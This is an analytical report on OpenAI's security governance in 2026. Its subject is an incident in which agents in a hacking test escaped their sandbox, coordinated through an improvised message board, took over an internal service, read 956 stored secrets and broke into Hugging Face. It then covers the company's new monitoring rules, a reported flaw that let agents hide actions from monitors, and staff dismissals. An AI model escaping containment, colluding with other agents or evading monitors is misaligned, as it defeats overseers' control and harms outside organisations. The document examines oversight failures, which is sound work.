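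In the reply the New York Times printed, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri did not confirm or deny that executives had turned the two employees down.

Reuters later reported a related problem. Three people familiar with OpenAI's practices said the company had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the environments where researchers test new models. They said employees often modified these tools for their own work, and the changes were not always checked for vulnerabilities. OpenAI said it now reviews its internal tools regularly.

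Most of the older complaints that Reuters described were about outsiders getting hold of OpenAI's secrets. Some employees were making them before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. It would be unfair to treat all of these complaints as predictions of the Hugging Face incident, but OpenAI might have had better-protected test environments by 2026 if it had acted on them.

### Bug reports from outsiders

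Outside researchers also told the New York Times that OpenAI at first disregarded the security flaws they reported. Their reports show how OpenAI responded to bad news, but they came in July and September 2026, so they were not early warnings about the tests.

In July the security company Hacktron told OpenAI that it had used an Anthropic model to find a way into OpenAI's systems. According to Reuters, three Hacktron researchers broke into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and reached some internal systems, including the shared code repository. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's CISO, told them in a shared Slack channel that it was "pretty sad" that they had gone to such lengths. "We just felt like they were angry at us," Hacktron researcher Mohan Pedhapati told the New York Times. Stuckey later apologised, and OpenAI paid Hacktron $6,500.

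Stuckey had some reason to be annoyed. Researchers can often prove that a flaw exists without going that far into a company's systems, and his staff would have had to check what these researchers had seen. But researchers who expect a scolding may not report the next flaw, and OpenAI would then learn of it from someone with worse intentions.

The other report came from the Objective-See Foundation and had stalled until Patrick Wardle contacted Stuckey and friends at the company. OpenAI fixed the bug and paid the foundation $500, which Wardle considered low for such a serious flaw. Pusateri said that OpenAI acted immediately on the flaws that outside researchers raised. That is hard to reconcile with Wardle's account, unless Pusateri was counting from when the right engineers saw the report.

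Two cases can't show how OpenAI handles bug reports in general, because researchers who got a quick and polite answer have little reason to contact a newspaper. Still, Wardle succeeded because he knew people at OpenAI. An employee worried about a test might also need personal connections, even though the company has official channels.

### From the first sighting to containment

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report. The descriptions of the emails come from DT Next. The start date of the June training run comes from Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), which draws on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference.

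| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew | Who could have stopped the tests | Why the tests went on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Months before July | Two employees emailed executives about poor monitoring | Top executives | The same executives | They wanted to release models on time, by the employees' account |
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents going online without permission | That team | Probably the people running the experiments | OpenAI has not disclosed whether the team told them |
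| 11 June | OpenAI began training a new, "highly persistent" model | Perhaps only the team from May | Research leaders | They may not have heard what the team had seen |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to a hacking test | On-call staff | On-call staff, or the people running the test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5–7 July | Responders found that agents had taken over a shared internal service, and they replaced it | Responders, and probably the leaders of incident response | Whoever approved the restart | Staff had fixed the flaws they knew about |
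| 8–13 July | Agents got online again and broke into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI | On-call staff, if an alert had reached them | OpenAI's monitoring did not catch it |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced the attack | OpenAI knew about the attack but not its own part in it | On-call staff | Nobody connected the attack with the tests |
| 19–20 July | Another alert led responders to the test | Responders, then executives | Responders | They stopped the test |

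The late-May sighting was probably the easiest opportunity OpenAI missed. Sixteen days later, OpenAI started training the persistent model, which appears to have led the attack. According to Willison, that model could read messages that earlier models had left behind. If the team had told the people planning the new run, the planners could have cleared the messages and closed the route to the internet before it started. OpenAI has not identified the team, so outsiders can't tell whether its members were researchers who found the behaviour interesting or security staff who should have opened an investigation.

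On 27 June the warning reached people whose job was to respond to it. They worked out that agents were using the message board and moving through the internal network, but advised that there was no need to stop the run, so no executive had to overrule them. OpenAI hasn't given their reasons. The test was meant to measure how well models could hack, so responders who saw apparent hacking may have thought the test was working. Giving on-call staff the right to stop a test would not have helped that day unless they had also understood what they were seeing.

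The restart on 7 July is harder to excuse. Two days earlier, responders had found that agents had gained administrator control of a service that many research projects used. They took the service offline, deployed fixes and told its maker about the flaw. But OpenAI wrote that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or understand the significance of agents communicating, although responders had linked the board to the test eight days before. The leaders seem to have treated the incident as a software flaw that staff could fix in a weekend, rather than as a group of agents that would look for another way out. Agents were back on the internet within about a day of the restart.

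According to Willison's timeline, OpenAI deleted the messages during this clean-up. This may not mean that anyone senior had read them, because the messages could have disappeared unread when OpenAI brought up a rebuilt copy of the service.

In July, responders had permission to stop the tests but no quick way to do so everywhere. The alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, and they began shutting the test down at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for the company's cybersecurity monitoring tool. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July, and on 29 July it shut down another saved version from the same model family that it had overlooked. The company has since started building tools to find and halt tests across all its systems.

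### Did executives overrule security, or did nobody with authority hear?

The emails are the best evidence that executives overruled people who pressed for security. If the employees' account is accurate, executives heard a specific complaint about monitoring and put the release schedule first.

Nobody has publicly described a security employee asking in June or July to stop the tests and an executive refusing. The on-call staff who looked at the test on 27 June thought it could continue. A release deadline is a weaker explanation for tests of a prototype that OpenAI did not plan to release, but it is still relevant because OpenAI was also testing GPT-5.6 Sol, and it uses such tests to decide which safeguards a model needs before release.

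Other evidence also suggests that warnings about the agents' behaviour did not reach people who understood them and could act. OpenAI acknowledged that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". Its plan for preventing another incident includes clarifying "decision rights" over pausing or ending such activity, which suggests that staff did not know in June who could stop a test. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), by the security advisory firm IANS, similarly points to gaps in both monitoring and governance.

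This explanation also suits OpenAI better, and OpenAI is the source of most of the evidence for it. A company under legal scrutiny would rather describe a missed message than a decision. According to Axios, Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI in the same week that it published its findings, and other states had asked it to preserve documents.

Outside researchers have checked only part of what happened. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reported that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The two organisations read about 1,300 agent transcripts and learned a lot about how the agents cooperated. But that period began after the sighting in May and the decision of 27 June, and the transcripts wouldn't show what managers had said to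 each other. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that two of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October had helped investigate the attack. The researchers and the company disagree about the reasons for the dismissals.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he alleges that the company "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped, which leaves open whether executives made a bad decision or never heard about the signs. In his own statement, Bonta blamed an internal culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. His office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had chosen to use a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California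 sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

OpenAI disputes these allegations. Pusateri said that the lawsuit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. Infobae's *Ojalá lo de Hugging Face no hubiese pasado* (2026) reported that Sam Altman called the incident a complete mistake but rejected the state's description of it. Altman also said he learned how serious it was from a member of the security team, who wrote that they had seen nothing like it in their career. At least one security employee could therefore reach the chief executive after the damage was done, but it is less clear whether the same person could have got his attention in June with an odd alert and a suspicion.

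Both explanations are probably partly right, and the refusal may have contributed to the missed warnings. By turning down better monitoring in the spring, executives would have left responders with less information in June to judge whether a strange pattern of activity was dangerous. This holds only if the emails were about tests like these. A court could settle that if it obtained the dated emails, the on-call staff's notes from 27 June and the approval for the restart on 7 July.

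### Test incidents at Anthropic, Google and Meta

Anthropic, Google and Meta did not know at the time that their own models had escaped from tests and attacked outsiders, according to the New York Times. Anthropic and Meta announced their incidents in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, so they may have looked for them because of it.

The New York Times did not report whether employees at those companies had warned anyone beforehand, as the two employees at OpenAI had.

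The newspaper reported that OpenAI had the most known incidents of concerning behaviour, including some that experts found the most troubling. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told it that this was "in some sense" a problem specific to OpenAI, which he thought had very bad security and sloppy training practices, though he added that the other companies were not much better. He has long criticised OpenAI, but the size of the attack supports his view, as METR and Redwood counted about 700 agents taking part. The number of incidents is weaker evidence, because OpenAI has spent months searching its agents' past activity and notifying the organisations affected, and a company that searches harder will find more.

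Outsiders have found security flaws at Anthropic too. In late October the start-up Cathedral Systems said it had hacked into the company's systems and reached Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive details of its models, according to Reuters. Anthropic confirmed that the intruders had accessed some business contact details and basic user account records.

Four companies with different executives and security teams all failed to notice their models attacking outsiders, so OpenAI's decision to turn down two employees can't be the general reason such attacks happen. All four probably underestimated what their models would do in a test. But OpenAI had more chances to find out, because its staff saw agents online without permission about six weeks before the break-in.

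## Did the 2026 incidents give security staff more weight?

On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff traced an alert to agents moving through the company's internal network and let the test continue. On 20 September, a research model got limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. Security had plainly become more important at the company in those 12 weeks. But executives seem to have made most of the major decisions, and OpenAI has described only one new power to stop work, which security staff share with researchers.

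### What OpenAI stopped

OpenAI had never before paused any of its AI development over safety concerns, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). It may also have been the first frontier developer to publicly slow a model because of cyber concerns, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The table lists the work OpenAI stopped between July and September.

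| What OpenAI stopped | Why | When the work resumed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier models in research clusters that could run code or use tools with internet access | The Hugging Face incident | Case by case over the following weeks |
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | The incident, and early signs of what Astra could do | After two weeks, at first on a smaller scale |
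| Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | The same reasons | 28 August |
| Astra work that did not meet the new security requirements | Astra's possible Critical rating on 7 August | As staff moved each workload to a more secure environment |
| Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | A research model getting online in September | 1 October |

Fortune (2026) reported on 1 September that these pauses had already delayed Astra's release by some weeks. In mid-August Mia Glaese, a research vice president who leads OpenAI's alignment work, said that the company was "very far from everything running back to normal", according to Forkast. On 1 September OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. The investigation of the attack probably cost less than the pauses. Experts told Fortune that its computing power cost between $4 million and $15 million,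 as Forlini reported, though nobody outside the company knows the full cost.

OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the incident had made them more urgent. This is partly true, because Astra's abilities would have triggered stricter rules under the Preparedness Framework anyway. But two employees had asked for better monitoring months earlier and, by their account, executives had put the release schedule first. OpenAI did not build that monitoring until a public break-in prompted it to in the summer of 2026.

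Security was only one reason for the pauses. OpenAI also wanted more evidence that its models behaved as intended before it restarted the largest run, and it moved safety and alignment experiments into the secure environments first. Researchers who study model behavior therefore gained influence too, and some of the delay would have happened even if every cluster had been fully secure.

### The 30-minute rule

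OpenAI's new monitoring uses detectors that inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each token (a word or part of a word). If they find something suspicious, automated investigators use more computing power to examine the model's actions and, where possible, its written reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. For a likely violation of a critical security boundary, OpenAI pages the safety, security and research teams. It expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

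On 19 July, responders began shutting the test down about five and a half hours after the alert. Under the new rule, they would have had 30 minutes.

The rule also changes what happens when the teams disagree. Suppose the researcher on call says that an agent is only doing what the test asked of it, and the security engineer isn't sure. In June, that kind of doubt left the test running. Under the new rule, it is a reason to stop, because the teams have not ruled out a real violation. If the company applies the rule as written, the test stops if the security engineer still has honest doubts after half an hour, even if she hasn't convinced the researcher.

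OpenAI hasn't said whether a security engineer may pause a run alone when the researchers insist that the alarm is false. It also hasn't said who may restart a run, which matters at least as much, because a pause achieves little if a research director can restart the run the next morning. On 7 July OpenAI restarted its tests after staff had fixed the flaws they knew about, and agents were back online within about a day.

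The rule is also narrow. OpenAI requires the monitoring for any use of Astra with tools, and for reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The rule therefore doesn't help an engineer who worries about a weaker model or about a colleague copying code.

How long the rule survives in its present form will depend on false alarms. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the system pages the three teams ten times a month and nine of the alarms are false. Staff clear six of the nine within half an hour, which leaves three needless pauses. If each pause costs $200,000 in idle chips and lost time, the rule wastes $600,000 a month. That is worth paying if the tenth alarm stops a break-in at another company. But the research director sees the three pauses and, in most months, no break-in. He can weaken the rule without attacking it by asking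 for a higher threshold for paging the teams, and outsiders would never hear about the change.

Whoever sets that threshold may therefore end up with more power than the people who answer the page, especially as the company automates more of the work. Greg Brockman wrote in *The Defender's Window*, his August guide for other companies, that AI already sorts through almost all of OpenAI's initial security alerts before a person sees them. The company is connecting more detections to automatic responses while keeping people responsible for the decisions with the highest impact. An automatic stop has the advantage that nobody can pressure it, as they could a junior engineer at night. But a security team that doesn't control the settings would have less influence than it had when its members read the alerts themselves.

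The monitors can also miss things. In October two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, disclosed weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they said they had not verified the fixes.

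### What the 20% buys

OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of the inference it monitors. Inference means running a model to produce output, as opposed to adjusting its weights. The 20% therefore applies to only part of the company's computing, and the effect on a project depends on how much of the project is inference.

Suppose a reinforcement-learning run uses 10,000 chips, with 6,000 running the model while it attempts tasks and 4,000 updating its weights afterwards. Monitoring requires another 20% of the 6,000, or 1,200 chips, which is 12% of the whole run. If the company has no chips to spare, the run takes about 12% longer. An evaluation is nearly all inference, so monitoring increases its compute by almost the full 20%, and a test that took five days takes six. If the company owns 100,000 chips and uses 15,000 of them for monitored inference, monitoring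 takes 3,000 chips, or 3% of the total.

OpenAI says the overhead varies a great deal between workloads, so these invented figures only show how to read the percentage. Even so, a security team that asked for this protection in the spring would have been asking research leaders to give up about one day in six of their testing capacity to guard against something that had not yet happened.

The money doesn't necessarily strengthen the security team, though. OpenAI hasn't said whose budget pays for the monitoring or who could cut it. If the monitoring uses chips allocated to the research department, the head of research has a reason to argue for less of it whenever the company divides up its computing power.

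### The engineers who moved

OpenAI also moved engineers to security work. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, published in early September, Brockman said "we actually took 25% of our production engineers and put them to securing ourselves". This matches what an unnamed source told Reuters about Thibault Sottiaux reassigning engineers in August. Brockman called the approach a "proactive incident", in which the company treats its own weaknesses as if an attack were under way. The engineers used Astra to search OpenAI's live systems for flaws that an attacker could actually exploit, and then to help fix them.

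Brockman didn't say how long the engineers would stay. If OpenAI had 400 production engineers and lent 100 of them for three months, security would gain as much work as 25 engineers do in a year. That is enough to clear a large backlog of known flaws, but once the engineers return to their old teams, the security staff have to maintain everything the engineers built. The engineers may also take better habits back with them, though that benefit would be hard to measure.

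Anthropic took similar steps. It said in a 31 August post that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. It also reportedly reassigned about 150 product engineers. These steps seem at odds with its argument earlier in August that its safeguards were strong enough that it didn't need to pause, although it may have been rejecting only a broader pause like OpenAI's.

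The companies had somewhat different problems to fix. According to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026), the Hugging Face incident was the only one disclosed by then in which a model had escaped a closed test. In the incidents at Anthropic and Meta, the models had internet access from the start, granted deliberately or by mistake. A stronger sandbox (the sealed environment in which a model runs code) would have done little to prevent those incidents. Those companies needed someone to check a test's connections before it began, with the authority to hold it back, and moving engineers doesn't create that authority.

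### Why it took an incident

Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, asked Brockman why OpenAI hadn't done all this earlier. Brockman's answer is the fullest any senior OpenAI executive has given.

He pointed out that the July test did run in a sandbox, but the agents escaped it in creative ways. He said that the industry had responded to models with strong hacking skills by restricting who could use them, and that defenders lost time as a result. He also argued that the same effort a couple of months earlier would have achieved much less, because the models that now find the flaws were weaker then.

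The last argument is reasonable for finding bugs in old code, but not for the failures that mattered most in July. Telling the incident response leaders about the agents' message board and extending monitoring to research required a decision and some computing power, not Astra.

Brockman also weakened his own case when he said that early in 2026 OpenAI had put some of its best engineers to work on a sandbox that would be as secure as possible on cloud infrastructure, because it expected its models to become good at hacking. "And we built that," he told Thompson. He didn't say whether the July tests ran inside it. The sandbox failed if they did. Otherwise, OpenAI let researchers test a dangerous model outside a much safer environment that it already had, and the security team's problem was that nobody with authority had made its tools compulsory, rather than a lack of tools. The August requirements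 make them compulsory for the riskiest work, which may be the most useful thing that security staff gained from the summer.

Brockman seems to understand well enough why security staff need influence. He repeated a saying from the security profession that offence is a technology problem and defence is a political one, since a defender has to win over the chief executive and everyone else whose work she slows down. His first piece of advice to other companies is to get their leaders' commitment. He also admitted that OpenAI had underestimated what its models could do in the real world.

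The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models' cyber skills* noted that Brockman's admission came a few weeks after the reported break-up of the Preparedness team, which OpenAI denies, and that the company had not said who now signs off on its assessments. The strictest security rules depend on the results of those assessments, so security engineers could lose much of the influence they have gained if the assessments get worse.

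### The September pause

The pause that began on 20 September is more informative than the summer pauses because the incident behind it was minor. A research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI says it contained the incident. Nobody has publicly described a victim on the scale of Hugging Face. OpenAI still stopped training all its most capable models, whereas in June it hadn't stopped a single test after a group of agents moved through its internal network, which was a more serious event.

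OpenAI also handled the restart differently. In July its staff had fixed the flaws they knew about and started again. In September it also looked for unknown flaws by having teams of AI agents try to break out of the research environments, and they found many. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes a company statement that weaknesses in open-source software and in OpenAI's own settings let the agents escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. One flaw was in Brotli, a data-compression tool that much web software uses. OpenAI fixed the problems, blocked internet access for the training and resumed on 1 October.

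So the security engineer who has always wanted to disconnect the research cluster would have got her way at OpenAI, at least for frontier training. The cluster now starts disconnected, and the head of research has to argue for a connection.

The less flattering reading is that the August overhaul hadn't worked very well. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, saying the new safety and security requirements were in place, and about three weeks later a model got online through a configuration error. The breakout exercise in September then found several more routes. OpenAI says agents couldn't "trivially exploit" any of them while hiding from its monitors, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out exploiting them with some effort. If the security staff had been free to decide when the August work was finished, they might have run that exercise before 28 August. No public account says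 whether anyone asked to.

OpenAI also had strong outside reasons to stop in September. Federal and state officials were already scrutinising it, and it had begun telling other organisations, eventually more than 100, about unauthorised activity by its agents. In terms of Gordon and Loeb's model, OpenAI's own loss from another breach had risen sharply, so a self-interested company would have spent more on security even if its culture had not changed.

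### Who made the decisions

Altman, Brockman and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained the summer's changes in public. Pachocki briefed reporters before the August announcement and talked about building tools to coordinate the pace of development across companies and countries. Sottiaux moved the engineers. Company leaders had the final word throughout this period under the Preparedness Framework. Dane Stuckey, the CISO, and his team may have proposed many of the measures, but no public account shows them ordering a pause or blocking a restart.

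Security staff still had some effect. Executives could not have written detailed rules on isolation and network controls by themselves, so the incident made them rely on the security team. A CISO who has spent a year planning how to isolate research clusters is in a strong position when a frightened president asks what to do. But influence that depends on executives being frightened fades as they calm down.

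OpenAI's public statements also give little support to the idea that security staff had been ignored. Responding to the Reuters investigation in November, spokesperson Elana Widmann said the company's recent actions "show that program doing its job". If the security programme was already working, its authority would not need to change. Brockman was more candid, telling Stratechery that there had been "a cultural change in a lot of ways", with much higher standards for how the company sets its policies.

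### After earlier shocks

OpenAI had also tightened its security before the 2026 incidents. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that the company had overhauled its protections after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a competing model that January. OpenAI believed that DeepSeek had copied its models through distillation. It limited discussion of some projects to cleared employees, kept some of its technology on offline computers, scanned fingerprints at office doors, and blocked outside internet connections unless they were explicitly approved.

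The last of these measures should have settled the argument about the research cluster a year before the Hugging Face incident, yet the agents still found a way online. Either the rule didn't properly cover the test environment or somebody had approved a path that turned out to be unsafe. Strict rules commonly weaken in both ways. Each exception looks sensible when a researcher asks for it, and a year later staff have lost track of how many there are.

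The other lesson from 2025 is that companies tend to guard against the last thing that went wrong. A rival's copying led to limits on who could learn about new projects, and an escape by AI agents led to sandboxes and monitoring. Neither response did much about an employee with bad intentions and a hidden microphone, which is what prosecutors alleged in October 2026. After that arrest, OpenAI said it was preparing a further stage of security work, according to UA.News' *OpenAI employees warned of security gaps for years*. If the pattern holds, companies will listen to security staff about insiders for a while, but staff will have to persuade them again about the next kind of threat.

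Microsoft's history shows that security can gain weight inside a company after an incident and later lose it. In early 2002, after a series of damaging worms, Microsoft stopped most work on Windows for about two months while thousands of engineers looked for security flaws. Two years later it made a set of security steps, including a final review before release, a standing requirement for its major products. Those steps became a model for other software companies, but they lost much of their force over 20 years as the business moved to products they suited less well. In 2024 a US government review board investigated how Chinese hackers had read American officials' email through Microsoft's cloud, and it found the company's security culture inadequate. Microsoft then tied part of its top executives' pay to security.

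### What would show that the gains are permanent

OpenAI promised in August to rewrite the Preparedness Framework. If the new version specifies who can stop a run, who can restart it, and whether a security official has to agree, that would be much better evidence than a procedure in a company post. Executives can quietly drop a procedure, but California requires large developers to publish and justify significant changes to their frameworks.

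Job advertisements and public statements over the next year should show whether OpenAI has hired permanent security staff to replace the engineers it borrowed. The share of computing power used for monitoring is also worth following, although a fall would be ambiguous, because more efficient detectors could do the same work with less computing power.

Competition will test all of this. On the day of the August announcement, Altman wrote that the whole field would have to agree on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime", ABC News reported. Anthropic was pausing some of its own work that summer, and customers and officials were watching, which made this commitment easier to make. It will be harder to keep if a rival releases a better model while OpenAI's largest run is waiting for a security review.

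The most convincing evidence that security staff had gained influence would be a company agreeing to delay an important release, some weeks ahead and with no incident in the news, because its security team said a test environment wasn't ready. Outsiders might never hear of it, since neither side would have much reason to tell a reporter. OpenAI could help by publishing how often staff have used the 30-minute rule, how many of those alarms were false, and how often someone overruled a pause. An embedded evaluator (an outside assessor with working access inside the company) could check the figures.

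## What power do security teams have over their own colleagues?

Security staff need an executive's help to delay a training run, but they have much more direct power over individual employees. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees whom its security team had questioned about a leak. Security investigators can look through a colleague's work records and ask to see their phone, although managers seem to make the final decision about the colleague's job.

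### How an insider-risk investigation works

Insider-risk staff usually start with access logs, the records of who opened which file, when, and from which device. Software compares each person's activity with what is normal for the job. It might flag a researcher who downloads 3,000 documents the week before she resigns.

Most employees whom security flags turn out to be innocent. Suppose, to use invented figures, five of a company's 5,000 employees are stealing from it, and a detection rule catches four of them but also flags 2% of the honest staff. The rule flags about 104 people, and 100 of them have done nothing wrong, so an investigator has to look further, for example by reading messages on company systems or asking a manager whether a download was part of a project. She learns a good deal about 100 innocent colleagues, most of whom will never know she investigated them.

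Compartmented projects, which only named people may see, keep secrets from spreading and shorten the list of suspects when one leaks. OpenAI's 2025 security overhaul included a version called "information tenting", according to McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) reports that the company also vetted staff more strictly. If a newspaper prints two facts, and only nine employees knew both, investigators will start with those nine. But any of the nine may have told a friend, or the reporter may have combined two sources who each knew one.

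Early in an investigation, security staff can usually read logs, open a case, inspect a company laptop, suspend an account and call a colleague in for an interview on their own authority. Because the company doesn't own an employee's personal phone, investigators can only ask to see it. The employee can refuse, but she may reasonably fear that refusing will make her look guilty. Her managers and the human resources department normally decide on punishment with advice from lawyers, who usually also have a large say in whether to call the police.

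### Why companies want this power

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's security team found a thumb-sized recording device in a conference room where leaders met and briefed government officials. The Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026) reports that someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into the back of a television. The FBI's investigation led to the arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, on 9 October. Prosecutors charged him with illegally using a device to intercept conversations. His lawyer says the allegations are wholly out of character and that he will contest the story emerging about his client.

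OpenAI's security team did much of the investigating, using the company's own AI models to trace the device. The room had no camera in late September, but prosecutors say footage from elsewhere in the office showed Alfozan near the room nearly a dozen times that month, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). By early October the room had a camera, which allegedly recorded him checking behind the television. The team also searched an unattended bag and found a second device, according to ABP Live's *Saudi National Arrested For Planting Recording Device At OpenAI San Francisco Office*. OpenAI fired Alfozan and referred the case to the FBI, and none of these steps delayed a model.

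The arrest is well documented, but prosecutors have not shown that Alfozan was engaged in espionage. OpenAI called the device sophisticated, while prosecutors identified it as a microcontroller that sells for $24 on Amazon. Both descriptions could be accurate if the sophistication was in the software. OpenAI recovered no files from the device's memory card and says it has no indication that Alfozan improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data. In a court filing, prosecutors described frequent messages between him and a member of the Saudi royal family about joining an AI initiative there, but they did not say that the royal had asked for the recording, according to Cybernews' *OpenAI bugging suspect reportedly in contact with Saudi royal* (2026). A judge denied Alfozan bail as a flight risk.

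Other cases give companies stronger reasons to worry. Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer whom a jury convicted in January 2026, had founded a start-up in China without telling his employer. Fortune's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms* (2024) reports that Google did not learn until three days after he resigned that he had presented himself as chief executive of a Chinese company at an investor conference in Beijing. Prosecutors have also charged three engineers with conspiring to steal trade secrets from Google and other firms, and say that confidential data went to places including Iran, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*. The accused in all these cases were legitimate employees, and a firewall does little to stop someone who already has access.

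Members of OpenAI's insider-risk team could investigate almost anyone in the company, but this power didn't protect their own jobs. OpenAI laid off some of them in 2025, The Information reported. Zafar's *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft* reports that the company confirmed the cuts and said it needed to adapt to a wider range of threats as it grew. The reorganisation may have been sensible, since a team built to catch leakers may lack the skills to catch foreign spies. Public accounts don't include how many people left or whether OpenAI replaced them.

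### The Astra story and the three dismissals

The October dismissals grew out of a dispute about how much of a model's reasoning people can read. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak co-led a paper arguing that developers should keep models' written reasoning open to monitoring. By summer 2026, some people at AI companies were discussing designs that would let a model think longer while writing down less.

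Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, wrote a proposal asking companies not to adopt such designs. According to Hindustan Times, Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel whose two dozen members included Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist. By August Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a director and a senior executive, and sent Greenblatt a copy without company secrets after OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it.

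Korbak was also working with Greenblatt on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for the investigation, and METR had contracted Greenblatt to help read the agents' logs. People inside OpenAI disagreed about how much METR should see. Mia Glaese, the research vice president, wanted to keep outsiders from viewing the company's intellectual property, while Korbak worried that METR would get too little access. He says he wrote to Greenblatt on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

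On 1 September The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the reporting "confused", though he also said publicly that he worried about starting an industry-wide race to build models that nobody can monitor. Within weeks an OpenAI official announced an internal investigation into the leak.

The company's global security investigations team then called in Balesni, Korbak, Jasmine Wang and others, and asked those three to unlock their personal phones. By Balesni's account, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the Signal chats with him. When they examined the phones, they saw that some of the researchers had set those chats to delete automatically. Greenblatt denies being the source and says he never gives confidential information to reporters.

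A week later, OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings at 2 pm and fired them. Korbak says the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and a security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). So a safety leader, not an investigator, delivered the decision, but it isn't clear who made it.

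#### What OpenAI says

OpenAI has not publicly accused any of the three of being The Information's source. It first said that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It later told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations. According to KJZZ, it also told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. This wording suggests that the evaluator work was at least part of the complaint, which would fit what Korbak and Balesni say they heard when OpenAI fired them.

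In a note The Indian Express (2026) reproduced in full, OpenAI's research leaders wrote on 9 October that the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They said they generally keep employment matters private, and that they agreed with the three that frontier models need to stay monitorable.

#### What the three say

All three deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company. They say OpenAI never told them in writing what they had mishandled. Korbak believes OpenAI fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni called the stated reasons a pretext but was later less certain, saying part of him wished the cause was only "a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", according to the Indian newspaper The Hans India.

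OpenAI gave a different reason to Wang, a programme manager on the safety team, saying she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says the company gave her that access for recruiting, and that she asked the IT department to remove it nearly a year earlier. The department didn't, and her phone's mail app mixed the executive's messages with her own. In September she opened a sensitive one by mistake. She says she told the executive immediately and asked IT again to remove the access, according to Financial Express.

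An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what the problem was. Investigators may have thought she opened messages deliberately or did something with what she read, but OpenAI has not publicly alleged either. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework limits employees to the access their jobs require. If her account is accurate, the company broke that rule by leaving her with access to an executive's inbox for months after she asked for it to be removed.

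#### What the disappearing messages show

Balesni and Korbak say OpenAI's leaders cited disappearing messages as a reason for firing them. OpenAI says it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley, and he has a point, because they limit what a thief can read on a stolen phone.

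Deleted Signal messages are weak evidence of a leak. Suppose investigators think there is a one in ten chance that a particular employee helped the leaker. If nine in ten guilty people and half of innocent Signal users would delete their messages, finding deleted messages raises the chance of guilt only to one in six.

They are better evidence that an employee discussed work where the company could not check what he said. That was a reasonable concern in September 2026, after state officials had asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI hasn't publicly given this as its reason.

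#### Was it retaliation?

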